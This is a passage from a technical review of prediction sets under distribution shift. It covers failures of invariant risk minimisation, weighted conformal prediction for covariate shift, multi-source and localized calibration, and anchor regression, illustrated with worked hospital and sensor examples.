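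Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear result is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the right one on the training distribution. In environments far enough from the training data, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor. If the varying features there have the opposite relationship with the label, its accuracy is close to zero. This does not show that training will find such a predictor, but nothing in the objective discourages it.

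More environments do not always help either. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces a well-known test of IRM to two binary inputs. The test uses images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green, and the label depends on the digit. In one of the paper's settings, the digit agrees with the label in 90% of images in every environment. The colour agrees with the label in 80% and 75% of images in the two training environments, but in only 10% in the test environment. The table shows the test loss, half the average squared error for labels coded as −1 and 1.

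| Predictor | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|
| Truly invariant (digit only) | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| Practical form of IRM | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 |

The practical form does worse than ordinary training, and Kamath and colleagues show that it can fail like this even with infinitely many training environments. It checks only a single multiplier w, which is a weaker condition than invariance, and predictors that use colour can satisfy it. Kamath and colleagues also found IRM very sensitive to sampling, because a predictor that is invariant in the population need not be exactly invariant in a finite sample. The practical form can work in other settings. When the digit agreed with the label in 75% of images and the colour agreed in 90% or 80%, depending on the training environment, it found the digit-only predictor, with a test loss of 0.375 against 0.985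 for ordinary training.

Conformal calibration doesn't remove the problem. With a 95% target in the table's setting, the practical form of IRM gives sets with one label when digit and colour agree and both labels when they disagree. These sets cover 97.8% of images in an equal mix of the two training environments, but 91% in the test environment. Ordinary training gives the same sets, because the two predictors rank the possible cases in the same order and calibration uses only that order.

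### Later methods for linear models

Later work resolves some of these objections for linear models. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty whenever the residuals are correlated with a selected input in any environment. The method identifies the right coefficients if, for every subset of inputs that includes a misleading one, the best-fitting coefficients differ between at least two environments. The sensor example meets this condition if two hospitals have sensors of different quality. The paper also gives a finite-sample bound on the estimation error, which IRM lacked.

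The method still has to search through subsets of inputs, as does invariant causal prediction in the worst case. With 25 inputs, there are more than 33 million subsets, and both methods took over half an hour in experiments in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The paper replaces the search with a standard gradient method. This can recover the causal model from only two environments, however many inputs there are, if the environments differ through random disturbances added to the inputs and those disturbances differ enough between environments.

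Neither method produces prediction sets, and finding the coefficients would not guarantee coverage. Fan and colleagues, like Arjovsky and colleagues, assume only that the mean is invariant, so the noise can still grow from one environment to another.

Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, make the stronger assumption that the noise is normal with the same variance in every environment. Pooled calibration would then be valid if the coefficients were known. They look for inputs that belong to the mechanism behind Y, which they distinguish from inputs that only have a stable association with it, such as a reading taken further downstream. A stable association is enough for coverage as long as it lasts. A hospital that is sure to keep its sensors can use their readings and get intervals less than half as wide, and compromises such as anchor regression are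 meant to keep part of this gain.

### Conformal prediction on top of IRM

Tang and Liu (2023) combine IRM with conformal prediction in *Conformal Inference for Invariant Representation*. They split each environment's data into a training part and a calibration part, fit IRMv1 on the training parts, and use the absolute error as the score. They then study two kinds of interval.

Tang and Liu's simpler method pools all the calibration scores. Their first theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α if the new case comes from an environment drawn at random from the same population as the old ones. The theorem sets no minimum number of environments. The subsampling method of Dunn and colleagues needs at least roughly 1/α − 1 environments, which Tang and Liu describe as a limitation they want to avoid.

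With few environments, the theorem is false as stated. Suppose each sensor's readings are always off by the same amount, too high or too low with equal probability, and that amount varies continuously from sensor to sensor. The mean is then invariant. With three sensors and equally many readings from each, the pooled 90% threshold is the largest of the three amounts. A fourth sensor exceeds it with probability 1/4, so coverage is 75%, no matter how many readings there are. With only one sensor, coverage is 50%.

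Coverage also falls short in less extreme cases. In the running example, average coverage was 87% with three randomly drawn environments pooled, 85% with two and 81% with one, again because cases from the same environment share its noise level. The theorem holds if the scores have the same distribution in every environment, but an invariant mean does not imply this.

The second, adaptive interval gives each new case its own threshold:

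1. Compute the (1 − α)-quantile of the calibration scores in each environment separately.
2. For the new case, take the mean and the standard deviation of the numbers that make up its representation Φ(x), and compare them with the averages of these two quantities in each environment.
3. Give each environment a weight that falls exponentially with the differences, and scale the weights to add up to one.
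4. Use the weighted average of the environments' quantiles as the threshold.

According to a second theorem, coverage at each input approaches 1 − α if the learned representation approaches a truly invariant one. The running example is also a counterexample to this theorem. Suppose two thirds of the environments are quiet, one third are noisy, and the inputs have the same distribution in all of them. The inputs then carry no information about the noise, and the weights are equal. The threshold approaches the average of the environments' quantiles, (2 × 1.64 + 4.93)/3, or about 2.74. It covers 99% of cases in quiet environments, 64% in noisy ones and 88% overall. More data, more environments and a perfect representation don't help, because an average of quantiles is generally not the quantile of the mixture.

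Tang and Liu propose a statistic for checking whether a representation is invariant. It averages the predictions in each environment, reweighted to match the inputs of a baseline environment, and measures how much these averages differ. But the estimated version doesn't use outcomes. If the weights are correct, each average estimates the mean prediction in the baseline environment whether or not the predictor is invariant, so a small value is not evidence of invariance.

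The adaptive interval can still be useful when the inputs do reveal the noise level. Tang and Liu simulated three environments with very different amounts of variation and set a coverage target of 95%. The adaptive intervals were shorter on average than the pooled ones, and their coverage varied less between simulation settings. The pooled intervals covered every case in some environments. However, the test cases came from the same three environments as the calibration cases, so the simulation does not test validity in a new environment.

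In an experiment with US stock prices, Tang and Liu treated each year as an environment. They trained and calibrated on data from 2014 to 2016, then predicted price changes in 2017 and 2018 with a target coverage of 80%.

| Interval | Coverage, 2017–2018 | Average length | Coverage, 2018 | Average length, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 80.7% | 21.5 | 83.4% | 21.5 |
| Adaptive | 79.5% | 17.4 | 78.1% | 15.4 |

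The adaptive intervals were 19% shorter over the two years, and their coverage was close to the target, though it fell about two percentage points short in 2018. Two test years are too few to tell whether this would continue. A year in which prices swung more widely, with no sign of it in the company data, would reduce the coverage of both kinds of interval, even if IRM had predicted the average change perfectly.

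## What if only the inputs change?

If the distribution of Y given the inputs is the same in every environment, a new environment can differ from the old ones only in how common each kind of input is. This is called covariate shift, and it applies when a user has found an invariant set of inputs and predicts from those alone. The prediction sets then need no margin for unknown changes in how Y depends on the inputs, but calibrating them requires enough cases that resemble the new ones and a way to give those cases more weight.

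### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced the standard method, weighted conformal prediction. It relies on the density ratio

w(x) = (density of x in the new environment) / (density of x in the source).

An input that is twice as common in the new environment has a ratio of 2. The method changes only the last steps of split conformal prediction:

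1. Compute the calibration scores as usual, and give the score of case i the weight w(Xᵢ).
2. For a new input x, add a score of +∞ with weight w(x) to stand in for the new case.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, and use the (1 − α)-quantile of this weighted distribution as the threshold.

Suppose a quarter of the patients at the source hospital are over 70, but half of those at a new hospital are. The ratio of the new share to the source share is 0.5/0.25 = 2 for older patients and 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 for younger ones. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so we can give each older patient a weight of 3 and each younger patient a weight of 1.

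In the first example, the two largest errors among the 19 calibration patients were 4.5 and 8.2 days. If five of these patients are older, including the one with the 4.5-day error but not the one with the 8.2-day error, the calibration weights add up to 14 for the younger patients plus 15 for the older ones, or 29.

- A younger new patient brings the total to 30. Errors of up to 3.7 days have 25/30 of the weight, or 83%, and errors of up to 4.5 days have 28/30, or 93%. The threshold is 4.5 days.
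- An older new patient brings the total to 32. Errors of up to 4.5 days now have only 28/32 of the weight, or 87.5%, and errors of up to 8.2 days have 29/32, or 90.6%. The threshold is 8.2 days.

The two thresholds differ only because the weight at infinity differs. That difference fades as the calibration sample grows, but the effect of the change in patient mix remains. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this effect with two groups, where weighting raises the threshold because the group with larger scores has become more common. If the errors have standard deviations of 1 for younger patients and 3 for older patients, the unweighted threshold approaches 2.65, which covers 81% of patients at the new hospital. The weighted threshold approaches 3.85, which covers 90%.

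### Why the weights are right

The proof adapts the rank argument:

1. Suppose we know all n + 1 cases, including the new one, but not which of them is new.
2. Without a shift, each case is equally likely to be the new one. With a shift, the probability that case i is the new one is proportional to w(Xᵢ). To see this, compare two arrangements of the same cases. Their likelihoods have the same factors except for the input that came from the new environment, and that input contributes its density ratio.
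3. The new score is therefore a random draw from the weighted distribution of all n + 1 scores. It is at or below the (1 − α)-quantile with probability at least 1 − α.
4. Replacing the new score with +∞ does not change whether it is at or below the quantile, so the user can compute the threshold without knowing it.

Step 2 assumes that the distribution of Y given X is the same in both environments. Otherwise, the ratio would also include a factor for the outcomes. The guarantee holds for any sample size, model and score. Lei and Candès add that if the ratio is bounded and no scores are equal, coverage exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by n.

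The price of weighting is that the sample behaves like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is

(w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ))² / (w(X₁)² + … + w(Xₙ)²),

which gives about 14 for the 19 patients above. Tibshirani and colleagues checked this rule on 1,503 measurements of the noise that airfoils make, with five inputs and a target of 90%. They created a shift by resampling the test cases with known weights, and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more from split to split with weights. It varied by the same amount when they used the ordinary method on unshifted data with a calibration sample cut down to the effective size.

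*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) bounds the coverage for a given calibration sample. The bound depends on the chi-squared divergence between the two input distributions and on the average ratio over the fraction α of the new population where the ratio is highest. It does not depend on the largest ratio, so a few very unusual patients need not make the bound useless. Raising the quantile level by an explicit amount gives the target coverage with high probability over the draw of the calibration sample.

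### Estimating the ratio

A researcher who designed the shift knows the ratio exactly. In a randomised trial, for example, researchers choose each patient's probability of treatment, which determines how the treated patients differ from everyone else. A hospital using a model from elsewhere has to estimate the ratio from unlabelled records instead.

One way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier to tell new inputs from source inputs. If it gives input x a probability p of being new, then p/(1 − p) is proportional to the ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on the airfoil data with logistic regression and with random forests, and average coverage was 91.0% with both. Logistic regression had an advantage because the artificial shift had exactly the form that it assumes. With random forests, the intervals were sometimes much longer. The forest sometimes gave an input a probability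 of 1 of being new, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

Lei and Candès prove how much an estimated ratio ŵ can cost. If ŵ is scaled to average 1 in the source, coverage is at least

1 − α − ½ E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|,

where the average is over source inputs. To see why, imagine an environment whose true ratio is ŵ. The prediction sets are exactly valid there, and the subtracted term is the total variation distance between that environment and the real one.

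If the hospital in the example estimates its share of older patients at 40% when it is actually 50%, the estimated ratios are 1.6 and 0.8 instead of 2 and 0.67. The penalty is then 10 percentage points, which lowers the guarantee to 80%. Actual coverage would fall less. With standard deviations of 1 and 3, the threshold would approach 3.46, giving 87.5% coverage.

Estimating the ratio gets harder as the number of inputs grows, but knowing what caused the shift helps. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of a low-dimensional variable, such as ancestry, that influences many genetic measurements. If only the distribution of ancestry has changed, the ratio for all the inputs together equals the ratio for ancestry alone, which is much easier to estimate.

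### A second chance to be right

Errors in the ratio may do no harm if the model is good. Lei and Candès estimate a lower and an upper quantile of Y given X, such as the 5% and 95% quantiles, and score each outcome by its signed distance from the interval between them, which is negative for outcomes inside the interval.

If both quantiles are correct, the score is at or below zero with probability 90% at every value of x. Its 90% quantile is then zero however the user weights the cases, so wrong weights have little effect. If the quantiles are wrong but the ratio is right, calibration corrects them. Coverage therefore approaches at least 1 − α as the data grow if either the ratio or the quantiles converge to the truth, under some further conditions on the weights and the density of the outcome. Statisticians call this property double robustness. If the quantiles converge, coverage also approaches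 the target at almost every input.

Lei and Candès tested the method on a medical version of covariate shift, predicting what would happen to all patients under a treatment that only some received. In eight simulated settings with 10 or 100 inputs, coverage was almost exactly the 95% target. However, the shift was mild. Each patient's probability of treatment was between 25% and 50%, so no patient's weight was more than twice another's.

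With larger shifts, the two chances are less independent than they seem, because both the ratio and the quantiles are hard to estimate where the source has few cases.

### When the inputs barely overlap

Even a perfectly known ratio cannot make up for missing data. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Prediction*, point out that the threshold is infinite exactly when the new case's share of the total weight exceeds α:

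w(x) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)) > α.

Since the ratio averages 1 in the source, the calibration weights add up to roughly n, the number of calibration cases. At a 90% target, the threshold is therefore finite only if n is at least about 9 × w(x). For a kind of patient who is 100 times as common in the new environment as in the source, that means about 900 calibration cases.

In the example with 19 patients, suppose that three quarters of the new hospital's patients are over 70. An older patient now has nine times the weight of a younger one. The calibration weights add up to 59. A new older patient adds 9, which is 13% of the new total of 68. Every older patient, and so three quarters of the hospital's patients, gets a set containing every possible outcome.

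Infinite sets always cover, so they can hide poor coverage elsewhere. If a proportion F of the sets are finite, Ying and colleagues show that the guarantee for those sets is only

1 − α/F.

With α = 0.1 and F = 0.25, this is 60%. They also saw the loss in simulations with a single input, which was normal with a standard deviation of 3 in both environments. As they moved the source mean away from the target mean, by up to 6, overall coverage stayed above 90%, but the share of finite intervals fell and coverage among them dropped below 90%. The drop was larger with smaller samples. Because overall coverage looks best when the method is least useful, they recommend reporting both numbers.

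Overlap tends to shrink as inputs are added, even if no single input shifts far. Suppose the inputs are independent and normal, and the mean of each is half a standard deviation higher in the new environment. If we use the population average of w² in the rule of thumb, 1,000 calibration cases are worth about 290 with 5 inputs and about 7 with 20.

An infinite set at least correctly indicates that the patient is unlike those in the source data. Capping large weights makes infinite sets rarer but changes the ratio, so the bound for estimated ratios applies.

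### Using several sources to fill the gaps

One hospital may have few older patients and another many. If the distribution of Y given X is the same at both, each hospital's data can supply cases the other lacks. Computing a weighted interval from each source and reporting the shortest loses the guarantee, because an interval that is too short by chance is more likely to be chosen. Ying and colleagues propose two alternatives.

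The first uses unlabelled data to select a few sources that together overlap well with the new inputs. It computes an interval with an error rate of α/G from each of the G selected sources and reports their intersection. The total error rate is at most α, and the intersection is finite if at least one of the intervals is.

The second treats the pooled data as one sample from a mixture of the sources, so it needs only the ratio between the new inputs and that mixture. Lei and Candès had suggested something similar. But real samples have fixed sizes, such as 100 patients from each hospital, whereas independent draws from the mixture would include a random number from each source. Ying and colleagues subtract a penalty for this difference, equal to the total variation distance between the two kinds of sample.

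The penalty can be so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. If two sources have 100 cases each and do not overlap, independent draws would split exactly 100 to 100 between them only 5.6% of the time. The penalty is then about 94 percentage points, even though pooling should help most in this situation. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative, and pooling did well in their simulations. The table shows one simulation, with a 90% target, ten strongly correlated inputs, between two and ten sources, and estimated ratios.

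| Method | Coverage | Finite intervals | Coverage of finite intervals | Average finite length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single source | 96.0% | 54% | 92.6% | 0.45 |
| Intersection of up to three sources | 98.0% | 44% | 95.5% | 0.52 |
| Pooling | 91.4% | 92% | 90.6% | 0.40 |
| Shortest interval | 92.6% | 83% | 91.2% | 0.42 |

The intersection did worse than a single source because its stricter error rate made more intervals infinite. The shortest interval looks acceptable here, but its coverage fell to 84.9% when the inputs were only weakly correlated.

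### Giving more weight to relevant sources

Pooling fails if the relationship between inputs and outcome is different in some sources. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Source Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, consider this likely in medicine. They predict missing outcomes at a target hospital. Their method tries to find the sources where the relationship matches the hospital's, so it needs some outcomes from that hospital.

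They begin with the case where the distribution of Y given X is the same at every site. Their estimate of the threshold combines a model of how the scores depend on the inputs with weights that correct for differences between sites and for missing outcomes. The error in coverage has one part that shrinks like 1/√n and another that is the product of the errors in the model and the weights, so each of those two errors can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4) without slowing the overall rate.

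When the sites may differ, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate the threshold from the target hospital's data alone.
2. For each source, estimate the target's threshold again, as if Y given X were the same at the source as at the target. This step corrects for differences in the inputs.
3. Measure how far each source's estimate is from the target's own.
4. Choose nonnegative weights that add up to one, with a penalty on each source that grows with the square of its discrepancy.
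5. Use the weighted average of the estimates as the threshold.

Hospitals can do this without pooling patient records, because they need to exchange only summary statistics.

The method works by finding the sources where the distribution of Y given X matches the target's, so it does not assume that every source matches. The coverage theorem applies when every source that doesn't match has zero weight, and even then coverage only approaches the intended level as the samples grow. Liu and colleagues designed the penalty to push those weights towards zero, but the theorem does not cover choosing the weights from the data. The method also requires the target's missing outcomes to be missing at random, meaning that among patients with the same inputs, outcomes have the same distribution whether or not the hospital recorded them.

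Liu and colleagues ran simulations with one target site and four sources, aiming for 90% coverage. In the hardest setting, the inputs differed strongly and outcomes at every source were 20 units higher than at the target, while the noise had an average standard deviation of 1. The method reached 90% coverage with shorter and less variable intervals than those from the target's data alone. Pooling all the sites with the absolute error as score gave intervals about five times as long. But a difference of 20 units is easy to detect, and even their "weak" violation was 7 units. A source that differs by half a unit would be harder to exclude, especially if the target has few outcomes for comparison.

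They also applied the method to 3,457 operations on children with heart defects in four US regions, 752 of which had no recorded length of stay. For one patient in the South, the 80% interval was more than 30 days shorter than the one based only on Southern data, a large reduction given that the median stay was 40 days. Pooling gave similar intervals, which suggests the regions did not differ much once the inputs were taken into account. The comparison covers only the length of the intervals, since nobody could check their coverage for patients whose stays were missing.

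### Calibrating near the new case

Ratio-based methods need unlabelled data from the new environment. Hore and colleagues avoid this by calibrating separately for each new case, using source cases with similar inputs. Their method, Multi-Source Randomly Localized Conformal Prediction, assumes that Y given X is the same in all environments:

1. Add random noise to the new input x to get a perturbed input x̃. The noise can be normal, or uniform within a ball of radius h around x.
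2. In each source, fit a model and a score on one half of the data.
3. Use the inputs in that half to estimate how densely each source's cases lie around x̃, and pick the source where they are densest.
4. In the other half of that source's data, weight each calibration score by the noise density at the distance between its input and x̃. With a ball, all cases within h of x̃ count equally and the rest not at all.
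5. Add a score of +∞ for the new case, weighted in the same way, and take the (1 − α)-quantile as the threshold.

Step 1 blurs the input, which loses information but creates a covariate shift with a known ratio. Suppose the new case comes from the selected source. Among all cases from that source whose perturbed input would be x̃, inputs near x̃ are more common than in the source as a whole, by a factor proportional to the noise density. Weighted conformal prediction with this factor as the weight therefore gives coverage of at least 1 − α for every x̃. There is no such proof for weights centred on x itself. Step 3 preserves the guarantee because it uses only x̃ and the half of the data not used for calibration.

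### The envelope of the sources

The new case usually does not come from the selected source, so coverage can fall short. To bound the shortfall, Hore and colleagues define the envelope distribution. At each x, take the highest of the K source densities, and divide by a constant B so that the result integrates to one:

envelope density at x = max over k of fₖ(x) / B.

B is 1 if the sources are identical and K if they do not overlap. For three normal sources with standard deviation 1 and means −2, 0 and 2, B is about 2.37.

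The test inputs must have a density relative to the envelope, which means that they never fall in a region where every source has zero probability. This condition is much weaker than requiring the test inputs to follow a mixture of the sources. In the example with three sources, a new environment with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 satisfies it, but no mixture of the three has a standard deviation below 1. A clinic that sees only 70- to 75-year-olds is not a mixture of general hospitals, although each of them has patients of that age. Mixing can only reweight whole hospitals, whereas the local method can use the relevant patients and ignore the rest. This is legitimate because the distribution of Y given X is shared, an assumption that uniform coverage does not require.

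With noise in a ball of radius h, coverage is at least

1 − α − 1/n − 2Lh(1 + 2M/B) − P(x̃ lands in a sparse region),

where n is the smallest number of training cases in any source.

The term 1/n allows for the chance that the estimated densities are badly wrong and the method picks a poor source.

The next term allows for differences inside the ball, since test patients might cluster at one edge and source patients at the other. A smaller ball reduces this term. M is the largest ratio of the test density to the envelope density. L limits how fast this ratio, and the corresponding ratio for each source, can change with distance.

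The last term is the probability that no source has more than a fraction τ of its inputs within distance h of x̃, where τ = 2√(2 log(2Kn)/n). A smaller h increases this probability. It also makes the prediction sets larger, because fewer cases are left for calibration.

The bound shows what can go wrong, but it is too loose to be a useful numerical guarantee. With ten sources and 2,500 training cases in each, τ is about 0.19. In five dimensions, a ball around the centre of a standard normal source needs a radius of about 1.5 to contain that share of its cases. The middle term then exceeds 30 percentage points even if L is only 0.1. Hore and colleagues also prove that coverage at a fixed input approaches 1 − α as the samples grow and h shrinks, if the envelope density is positive around that input and the score distributions vary smoothly. The radius has to shrink slowly, because halving it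 in five dimensions leaves only about 1/32 as many cases in the ball.

### Results with ten sources, satellite images and health data

Actual coverage was much better than the bound. In the main simulation, each of the ten sources had 5,000 cases with five normally distributed inputs. Each source had negative means for a different pair of inputs and positive means for the other three, all of the same magnitude. The test inputs came from ten distributions built the same way but with means of a different magnitude, so they were generally not a mixture of the sources. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target as the magnitude of the test means varied.

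Hore and colleagues compared this with two ways of combining local p-values from all ten sources. Using the largest p-value, as Yang and Jin do, or the average gave coverage close to 100% and much longer intervals. This is expected for the largest p-value, because a source with hardly any cases near x̃ cannot rule out any outcome.

Coverage stayed near 90% and the intervals were shorter when the sources were more spread out, since some source usually had data near the test inputs. With identical or nearly identical sources, coverage rose above the target as the test inputs moved away from them.

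The first test on real data again used satellite images of 62 types of site, this time with five world regions as sources. The method compared images using 16 numerical features. Over 50 repetitions, its prediction sets included the correct label for 88.59% of the test images, with a median of 7.12 labels per set. Coverage was near or above 90% in Africa, the Americas and Oceania but lower in Asia and Europe, even though the sets there were larger. The overall result does not show whether this is because the features relate to the labels differently across regions or because the neighbourhoods were too coarse to capture the difficult images.

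The second test used the medical expenditure survey, again with white and non-white respondents as the two sources. Coverage was between 89.4% and 89.8% in the three survey panels. It was about 88% for white respondents and between 90% and 91% for non-white respondents. It also remained stable when the share of white respondents in the test data varied from 0% to 100%.

In both of these tests, the new cases were drawn from a mixture of the sources. The evidence that the method works beyond mixtures therefore comes from the simulations, which were built so that the distribution of Y given X was the same everywhere.

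## What protection remains when invariance is only partial?

Weighting corrects for a change in the inputs only if the distribution of Y given those inputs is exactly the same in every environment, and often it isn't. A hidden confounder, which is an unrecorded factor such as frailty, can influence both a patient's test results and their length of stay. There may then be no set of recorded inputs with an invariant relationship to the outcome.

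Some methods offer partial protection by using the differences between existing environments to learn in which directions the data tend to shift. They then limit how much further shifts in those directions can worsen predictions. But most of these methods bound the squared error, which does not guarantee the coverage of a prediction set.

### Anchor regression

An anchor is a variable, such as the hospital or the year, that influences the rest of the system without being influenced by it. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, assume a linear model for the inputs X, the outcome Y and any hidden variables H:

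(X, Y, H) = B · (X, Y, H) + ε + M · A,

where A is the anchor, B and M are fixed but unknown matrices, and ε is noise that is independent of A. The anchor may act directly on the outcome and on the hidden variables as well as on the inputs.

For a linear prediction with coefficients b, split the residual into the part that the anchor explains and the rest. If the anchor is the hospital, the explained part is the average residual at each hospital. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

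(mean square of the unexplained part) + γ · (mean square of the explained part).

With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. With γ = 0 the method compares patients only within each hospital. As γ grows, it pushes the average residual at every hospital towards zero.

The main theorem gives γ a precise meaning. For any b, the objective equals the largest mean squared error over all environments in which a fixed vector v replaces M · A, provided that

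v vᵀ ⪯ γ · M E[A Aᵀ] Mᵀ.

Under this condition, the new shift must lie in a direction in which the anchor moved the system in training, and it can be at most √γ times as large as the typical (root mean square) training shift in that direction. The noise ε must keep the same distribution as in training.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with one input:

X = A + H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y,

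where A is −1 or 1 with equal probability and H, ε_X and ε_Y are standard normal. We can think of two hospitals, coded −1 and 1. At a new hospital, a number t takes the place of A, and the prediction bX has a mean squared error of

(1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

For shifts of up to √γ, the coefficient with the lowest worst-case error is (γ + 4)/(γ + 2). As γ grows from 0, this coefficient falls from 2 towards 1, the causal effect of X on Y. The table also shows how intervals with 90% coverage in the training data perform at new hospitals.

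| γ | Coefficient | Half-width | Squared error at t = 2.24 | Coverage at t = 2.24 | Coverage at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.29 | 8.0 | 73% | 16% |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.15 | 5.4 | 82% | 46% |
| 5 | 1.29 | 3.33 | 4.4 | 89% | 82% |
| ∞ | 1 | 3.68 | 5.0 | 90% | 90% |

A γ of 5 protects against shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24. At that limit, it has the lowest squared error of the four. Its interval is 9% shorter than the one based on the causal effect, and its coverage is only one percentage point lower. The causal effect has a lower squared error than a γ of 5 once the shift exceeds about 3.5.

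According to Bühlmann, the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case squared error when shifts can be arbitrarily large but do not act directly on the outcome. They can be a poor choice for other shifts. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable instead of the input, predictions from the known causal effect had a larger error than ordinary regression at every shift size they tried.

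### From squared error to coverage

Suppose the mean squared error is at most R in every environment in some class. Chebyshev's inequality, used earlier with a limit on the variance, then gives a half-width of

√(R/α),

which is 3.16√R for 90% coverage. Because R limits the squared error rather than the variance, this also allows for predictions that are too high or too low on average. Anchor regression supplies R directly, because the theorem says that R is the value of its objective. With finite data this value is an estimate, so the guarantee is only approximate.

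The factor of 3.16 is needed when nothing else is known about the errors. If they are normal with mean zero and variance R, 1.64√R is enough. If their density has a single peak at zero, Gauss's inequality gives 2.11√R. Without any such assumption, an interval based on 1.64√R is guaranteed only 63% coverage, because up to 37% of the errors could lie just outside it.

In the example with γ = 5, R is 4.43 and the Chebyshev half-width is 6.65, about twice what the table suggests is necessary. The linear model behind the theorem allows a shorter interval. A fixed shift adds the same amount to every error and leaves the distribution of the unexplained part alone. By the theorem's condition, this amount is at most

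√(γ · mean square of the explained part).

We can therefore add this maximum offset to the 90% quantile of the absolute unexplained residuals. This gives a half-width of 3.30 + 0.64 = 3.94 and works for any noise distribution. If we also use the fact that the noise is normal, the half-width falls to 3.46. Converting only the final error bound into an interval thus ignores much of what the model assumes.

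Anchor regression can also help users who treat environments as random draws. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that if X, Y and A are jointly normal, the objective equals a quantile of the mean squared error across values of the anchor. For the 90% quantile, γ is about 2.71. An interval of ±3.16√R then covers at least 90% of cases in 90% of new environments, which is (0.1, 0.1)-coverage when environments are large. This guarantee requires the new anchor value to come from the same normal distribution as the old ones.

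### Predicting a whole distribution

If a model predicts the whole distribution of Y, its 5% and 95% quantiles already form an interval, so no conversion from squared error is needed. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2025) names two earlier attempts to make such predictions robust using ideas from causality.

Distributional anchor regression, which Kook, Sick and Bühlmann proposed in 2022, uses transformation models, which describe the distribution of an outcome by transforming it into a simple one, such as the normal. The method replaces squared error with the likelihood and penalises generalised residuals that the anchor can explain. This makes it suitable for outcomes such as ordered categories, or stays that have not yet ended. But the penalty does not guarantee coverage, because the interval has the right coverage only if the predicted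 quantiles are right in the new environment.

*Invariant Probabilistic Prediction* (Henzi, Shen and colleagues, 2023) judges predictions by proper scoring rules, which are losses whose average is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. It proves that probabilistic predictions cannot, in general, be both invariant and robust under arbitrary shifts.

A simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose Y is normal given x, and the logarithm of its standard deviation is a + bx. A common scoring rule is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the outcome. Even a perfect forecast has an average log score of

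a + b · E[X] + 1.42.

If b is positive, the score gets worse without limit as the average input rises, although the forecast remains correct. If the noise had constant size, the squared error of the correct point prediction would be the same everywhere.

Henzi and colleagues restore invariance in a linear model with normal noise of varying size by choosing a suitable score and restricting the shifts. For example, the log score of the correct forecast in this model is invariant under shifts that leave the average input unchanged. Their method minimises the average score plus a penalty on its variance across environments.

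Environments with equal scores can have different coverage, however. For example, the log score of a normal forecast with a fixed standard deviation depends on the outcomes only through the squared error, so two environments with the same mean squared error have the same score. If that error equals the forecast's variance, coverage of the 90% interval can be anywhere from 63% to 100%. The perfect forecast, by contrast, has 90% coverage in every environment, including those where its score is poor. Users of such a method should check coverage in each environment separately.

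### Using unlabelled records to allow for a hidden factor

García Meixide and Ríos Insua use the inputs from the new environment, which the methods above do not need. In the example with two hospitals, comparing the hospitals' averages gives a slope of 1, the causal effect. Comparing patients within a hospital gives a slope of 2, because a high X also suggests a high value of the hidden factor. Both slopes are useful for prediction. If unlabelled records show that X averages t at a new hospital, the best prediction for a patient there is

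t + 2(x − t).

Its error has variance 3 for every t. A 90% interval needs a half-width of 2.85, compared with 3.68 for the causal effect alone, and keeps its coverage under shifts of any size.

With several inputs, the prediction is βᵀx + KᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the inputs in the new environment. The vector β contains the causal effects, and K is the covariance between the inputs and the part of Y that they do not cause. The method puts prior distributions on the unknown quantities and averages over their uncertainty.

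It rests on strong assumptions:

- The relationship is linear and the errors are normal.
- K is the same in every environment.
- The environment affects the outcome only through the inputs.
- The average inputs vary enough between environments to separate β from K. With p inputs and an intercept, this takes at least p + 1 environments.

As the last condition comes closer to failing, the answer depends more on the prior. A change in K does more harm. If the hidden factor had the opposite effect on Y at the new hospital, the interval of ±2.85 would cover only 61% of patients, while the wider interval based on the causal effect would still cover 90%.

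García Meixide and Ríos Insua tested the method in simulations with 2, 5 or 10 inputs and between 200 and 2,000 cases, aiming for 95% coverage. Average coverage was 90% to 96%, compared with 80% to 91% for ordinary regression. The new method's coverage was lowest with the smallest sample and the most inputs. The simulations satisfied the assumption about K, so they show how well the method estimates its model but don't test what happens when the model is wrong.

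They also predicted body mass index in Madrid from data on Spain's coastal provinces, treating sex, cholesterol and glucose as hidden. Coverage was 95%, but one test region is little evidence. They leave open whether coverage approaches its target in general as the data grow.

### Which conditions can the data test?

Some conditions of anchor regression can be tested. One is that some choice of coefficients makes the average residual zero for every value of the anchor. If no choice does, the worst-case error grows without limit as γ increases. Another is that anchor regression gives the same coefficients at γ = 0 and as γ tends to infinity. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the squared error stays constant under shifts of any size in the directions seen in training.

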